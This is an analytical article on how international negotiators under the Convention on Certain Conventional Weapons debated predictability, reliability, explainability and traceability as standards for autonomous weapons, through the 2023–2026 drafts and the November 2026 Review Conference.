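The US Department of Defense addresses predictability mainly through testing. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012, requires tests to show that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The weapon must also complete its attack within a time and area consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions, or else stop or ask the operator for further input. If its operating state changes, for example through machine learning,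 it must be tested again.

The reference to adversaries matters because an enemy can choose what the weapon's sensors detect. The limits on time and area give some protection even against tricks the testers did not foresee. But the Directive does not specify who must anticipate how the weapon will function. A weapon could function as its testers anticipated and still surprise the soldier who launched it, though the Directive reduces this risk by requiring controls that trained operators can understand. The Directive is also only a policy, so the department can rewrite it. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive all but the legal part of this review in cases of urgent military need.

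The ICRC wants binding law on autonomous weapons. In 2021 it proposed that states ban unpredictable ones, which it defined as those designed or used in such a way that their effects cannot be "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". It also wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit what all others can target, where they can operate and for how long.

Because the definition covers use as well as design, the same weapon could be lawful over the open sea but unlawful over a port. The word "explained" makes the test stricter than a requirement to predict effects. A system that had recognised tanks correctly for years might be predictable in familiar conditions but would still fail if nobody could sufficiently explain its effects. The ICRC did not specify how much understanding is sufficient.

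Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the ICRC contrasted autonomous weapons with a bullet, which has a distinct and predictable trajectory. A bullet can miss and hit the wrong person, but it doesn't search for another target.

### How the Geneva drafts changed

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to write a "set of elements of an instrument" but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft as the talks went on.

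The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) would prohibit using lethal autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. The word "anticipated" goes beyond Article 51, which mentions only limiting effects.

The draft also advises states to ensure that the people responsible for using a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, for example by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. It advises states to use testing and training so that commanders and operators understand the weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. It also advises states to ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change the parameters of its own mission without human intervention, for instance by learning during use.

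Only the first of these provisions is a prohibition; the others set out what states "should" do. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots asked the group, in *Box IV* (2026), to turn the section on testing and training into legal requirements.

The December draft omitted the word "predictable", but the 2026 drafts restored it. By August, the chair's text advised states to ensure that a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets in a predictable and reliable manner, and that its functioning and effects are predictable, explainable and traceable. The chair had removed the word "adequate" because some delegations found it ambiguous. The draft now set a standard for the weapon itself as well as for what people should know about it.

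### The argument of September 2026

The group debated this standard on 2 September, during its final week. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is an unofficial speech-recognition transcript of the session, so its wording may not be exact.

Pakistan made the most detailed case for the four terms. Another paragraph of the draft asked people to decide whether using a weapon would be lawful, based on its anticipated effects. To do this, they must be able to anticipate the weapon's behaviour, which requires predictability, and the weapon must behave that way consistently, which is reliability. The draft also required investigations and individual accountability, which Pakistan argued would be impossible after an attack unless the weapon had been traceable and explainable from the start.

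Russia objected that the terms were unclear and that nobody knew how states would apply them. It was willing to help define them, but would not accept a text that mentioned them without defining them. The United Arab Emirates also complained that the terms had no agreed definitions, though it wanted weapons to be predictable enough for the people in charge to make informed decisions.

The word "traceable" gave some support to these complaints. Pakistan connected it with holding people accountable. But according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's session, the United Kingdom pointed out that the term usually means being able to reconstruct the data and logic behind an AI system's output, which is close to explainability, rather than tracing a weapon back to the person responsible.

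The next day, a delegate from Nottingham University proposed definitions of all four terms. The delegate defined predictability as the ability to reliably anticipate a weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. This definition is clear enough to use, but states could still disagree about which conditions are foreseeable. For example, any army can foresee that the enemy will use decoys, but it may not know what a particular decoy will look like.

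The United States objected for a different reason, saying the law contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon and any such requirement should be linked to the existing rules on attacks. It proposed that states test a weapon's reliability so that people can understand its anticipated effects and use it lawfully. China wanted to delete "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" to avoid interfering in states' domestic affairs. The table shows what delegations wanted to do with the word "predictable".

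| Proposal | Delegations that supported it on 2 September |
|---|---|
| Keep the word | Pakistan, Brazil, Ireland, Belgium, Austria, Norway, Chile, Mexico, Peru, Spain, Panama, Ukraine |
| Add a qualifier such as "adequately" | France, Australia, Singapore, Japan, Turkey, United Kingdom, Israel |
| Define or reword it first | Russia, India, United Arab Emirates |
| Drop it but keep reliability | China, United States |

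The last proposal would have removed something a commander needs, because a reliability test shows how often a weapon fails but not where it is likely to fail. However, China and the United States would both have kept the wording about understanding a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances, which partly meets the same need.

The first two groups in the table disagreed less than it appeared. Turkey feared that "predictable" without a qualifier would require a guarantee that nobody can give for a complex system. Norway replied that nobody reading the text in good faith would take it to require certainty, and Pakistan said the next day that it was not seeking absolute predictability.

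Australia proposed the most useful threshold, which is that a weapon should be predictable enough to inform the human judgement its lawful use depends on. By that standard, a rough forecast might be enough for a weapon that shoots down missiles far out at sea, but it would not be enough for one used in a town, where the commander has to judge the danger to civilians street by street.

### Is anticipating effects a new duty?

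Delegations also disagreed about the prohibition on weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited". Israel wanted to delete "anticipated". It argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected civilian harm from the information available, but doesn't make a weapon unlawful just because its effects can't be anticipated. Israel considered a requirement to anticipate effects impossible to implement because unexpected things often happen in battle.

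The United States was willing to work with the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects, but opposed a new prohibition because it thought existing ones already covered the matter. This objection is hard to reconcile with Israel's fear that the paragraph would introduce a new standard, since a paragraph that prohibits only what existing law already prohibits would not introduce one.

Switzerland asked how states could comply with humanitarian law, for example by assessing harm to civilians, if they couldn't predict a weapon's effects. Utrecht University similarly argued that the rules on precautions and proportionality assume attackers can foresee the effects of their attacks, even though the treaties don't list predictability as a separate requirement.

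Israel is right that the law allows for surprises, but the draft would have allowed for them too. A gunner can anticipate how widely her shells will scatter and still be surprised by where one lands. The draft's prohibition would apply when she had no sound basis for expecting one result over another.

Israel's stronger point is that a reasonable effort sometimes leaves a commander knowing very little. This is a good excuse if she couldn't find out who was in a building, but a weaker one if she doesn't know how her own weapon behaves, because her army chose the weapon and could have tested it before the war.

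### Testing and later changes

The draft advised states to test how a weapon performs, including through simulations. Several delegations wanted the simulations to be realistic, and Ireland thought purely virtual ones would not be enough. Mexico wanted the tests to reflect how unpredictable real combat is. Brazil warned against wording that might suggest states could try out autonomous weapons in real operations. The United Kingdom thought simulations would be unnecessary if a state could establish a weapon's performance another way.

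An earlier version had called for simulations in "variable" environments, and Utrecht University noticed that this word had been deleted. Without it, a state could test a weapon in a narrow range of conditions and still claim to have followed the advice. Such tests could easily miss factors that make the weapon behave differently in other conditions.

Another paragraph required states to review a weapon again after any modification with a substantial impact on how it selects and engages targets or on its anticipated effects. New Zealand pointed out that a state might not know whether the impact was substantial until it had carried out the review. This problem is particularly serious for neural networks, because engineers who retrain one to recognise a new type of truck may not know what else they have changed. Russia considered the paragraph redundant and wanted to delete it.

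### What survived in the final report

On the morning of 3 September, the chair presented a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript, he said he had tried to clarify what the disputed terms required. In the new version he left out "explainable", asked that weapons be "adequately" reliable, and kept "predictable" and "traceable".

That afternoon, the United States said it would prefer to delete the whole provision, and Israel agreed. Pakistan, Ireland, Austria, Panama, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru defended it, according to the United Nations transcript. In den Bosch set it aside for further work.

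The group adopted its final report by consensus the following night. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, says the final version removed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. But the language on anticipated effects remained. A few days later, in den Bosch summarised the report at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said its measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances.

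It is less clear what happened to the prohibition on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited. Human Rights Watch says that the report restricts systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law, but neither its account nor the chair's summary mentions this prohibition. The United States was still asking for significant changes to it on 3 September. On the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey referred to the paragraph on legal reviews as number 37. It had been number 38 the day before, so the negotiators had probably cut or merged an earlier paragraph, but we can't tell which one from the numbering.

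Utrecht University had argued on 2 September that losing the four terms need not matter much, because the ability to anticipate a weapon's effects "essentially means predictability" and other paragraphs would therefore preserve most of the substance. That is largely true for a commander who takes the final report seriously, since she can't understand a weapon's anticipated effects unless somebody could anticipate them.

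The earlier draft was broader because it also covered the weapon's functioning, not only its effects. A supervisor who has to stop a group of drones before they cross a hospital's airspace needs to know where they will go, even if they are certain to destroy their target. The wording about effects covers this only if readers include effects that occur on the way to the target.

The earlier draft also gave engineers a clearer task, because they can design a weapon to be predictable and test whether it is. A requirement that people "can" understand the anticipated effects is easier to meet formally, for example by giving the operators of an erratic weapon a longer manual. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version also dropped references to design and development.

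Learning from mistakes may be harder without traceability. If a weapon attacks a bus, investigators need its records to find out whether a sensor failed, the enemy deceived the weapon or someone chose the wrong setting. Utrecht University had suggested adding an instruction for states to keep operational logs.

If the prohibition is missing, its absence matters more than any of the four terms. It would have barred a commander from using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate. Advice to make anticipated effects understandable doesn't cover that case. Without the prohibition, she has to rely on existing law, which clearly prohibits weapons whose effects she cannot limit. Israel and Switzerland disagreed on whether that law also requires her to anticipate those effects.

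### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the work of the group of experts. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties start negotiating rules. Early on 21 November, the conference instead gave the group two years to develop an instrument. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference chose "develop" because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate".

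The group will recommend whether the instrument should be binding, and one option is a new protocol to the CCW, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement, although the UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and again urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons.

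By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, or about 55 per cent of its members. Because the parties decide by consensus, this majority could not start negotiations by itself.

Supporters of binding rules, such as Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International, want new law before autonomous weapons become entrenched in military practice (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). The UN human rights office has warned that weapons targeting people could also reach armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Austria argued in September that without binding rules, countries would interpret the law in many different ways, and that another round of discussion without a mandate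 to negotiate would not settle their differences.

Turkey's statement on the final report illustrates Austria's concern about differing interpretations. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations, and that even its "must" provisions applied to each state only to the extent of its existing obligations. Turkey also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

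Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that humanitarian law already applies fully to these weapons, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It wants each state to choose its own methods of human control. It also argued that autonomous weapons have big advantages that can reduce the harm done in war. That may be true of some, but an army can't know that a weapon will spare civilians unless it can anticipate the weapon's effects. The potential benefits are therefore a poor reason to reject a ban limited to unpredictable weapons.

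A binding rule would also need a standard that states could check. Ireland pointed out that the CCW's protocol on mines and booby traps already contains technical specifications that go beyond general humanitarian law. For example, when armies scatter anti-personnel mines from aircraft or fire them from artillery, no more than 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. These limits let an army predict when the danger will be almost over, though not who will step on a mine, and engineers can test whether the mines meet the standard.

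States could set a similar time limit for autonomous weapons. Agreeing on a maximum rate of wrong attacks would be harder, because a weapon that stays below that rate in an empty desert may exceed it in a farming district full of tractors.
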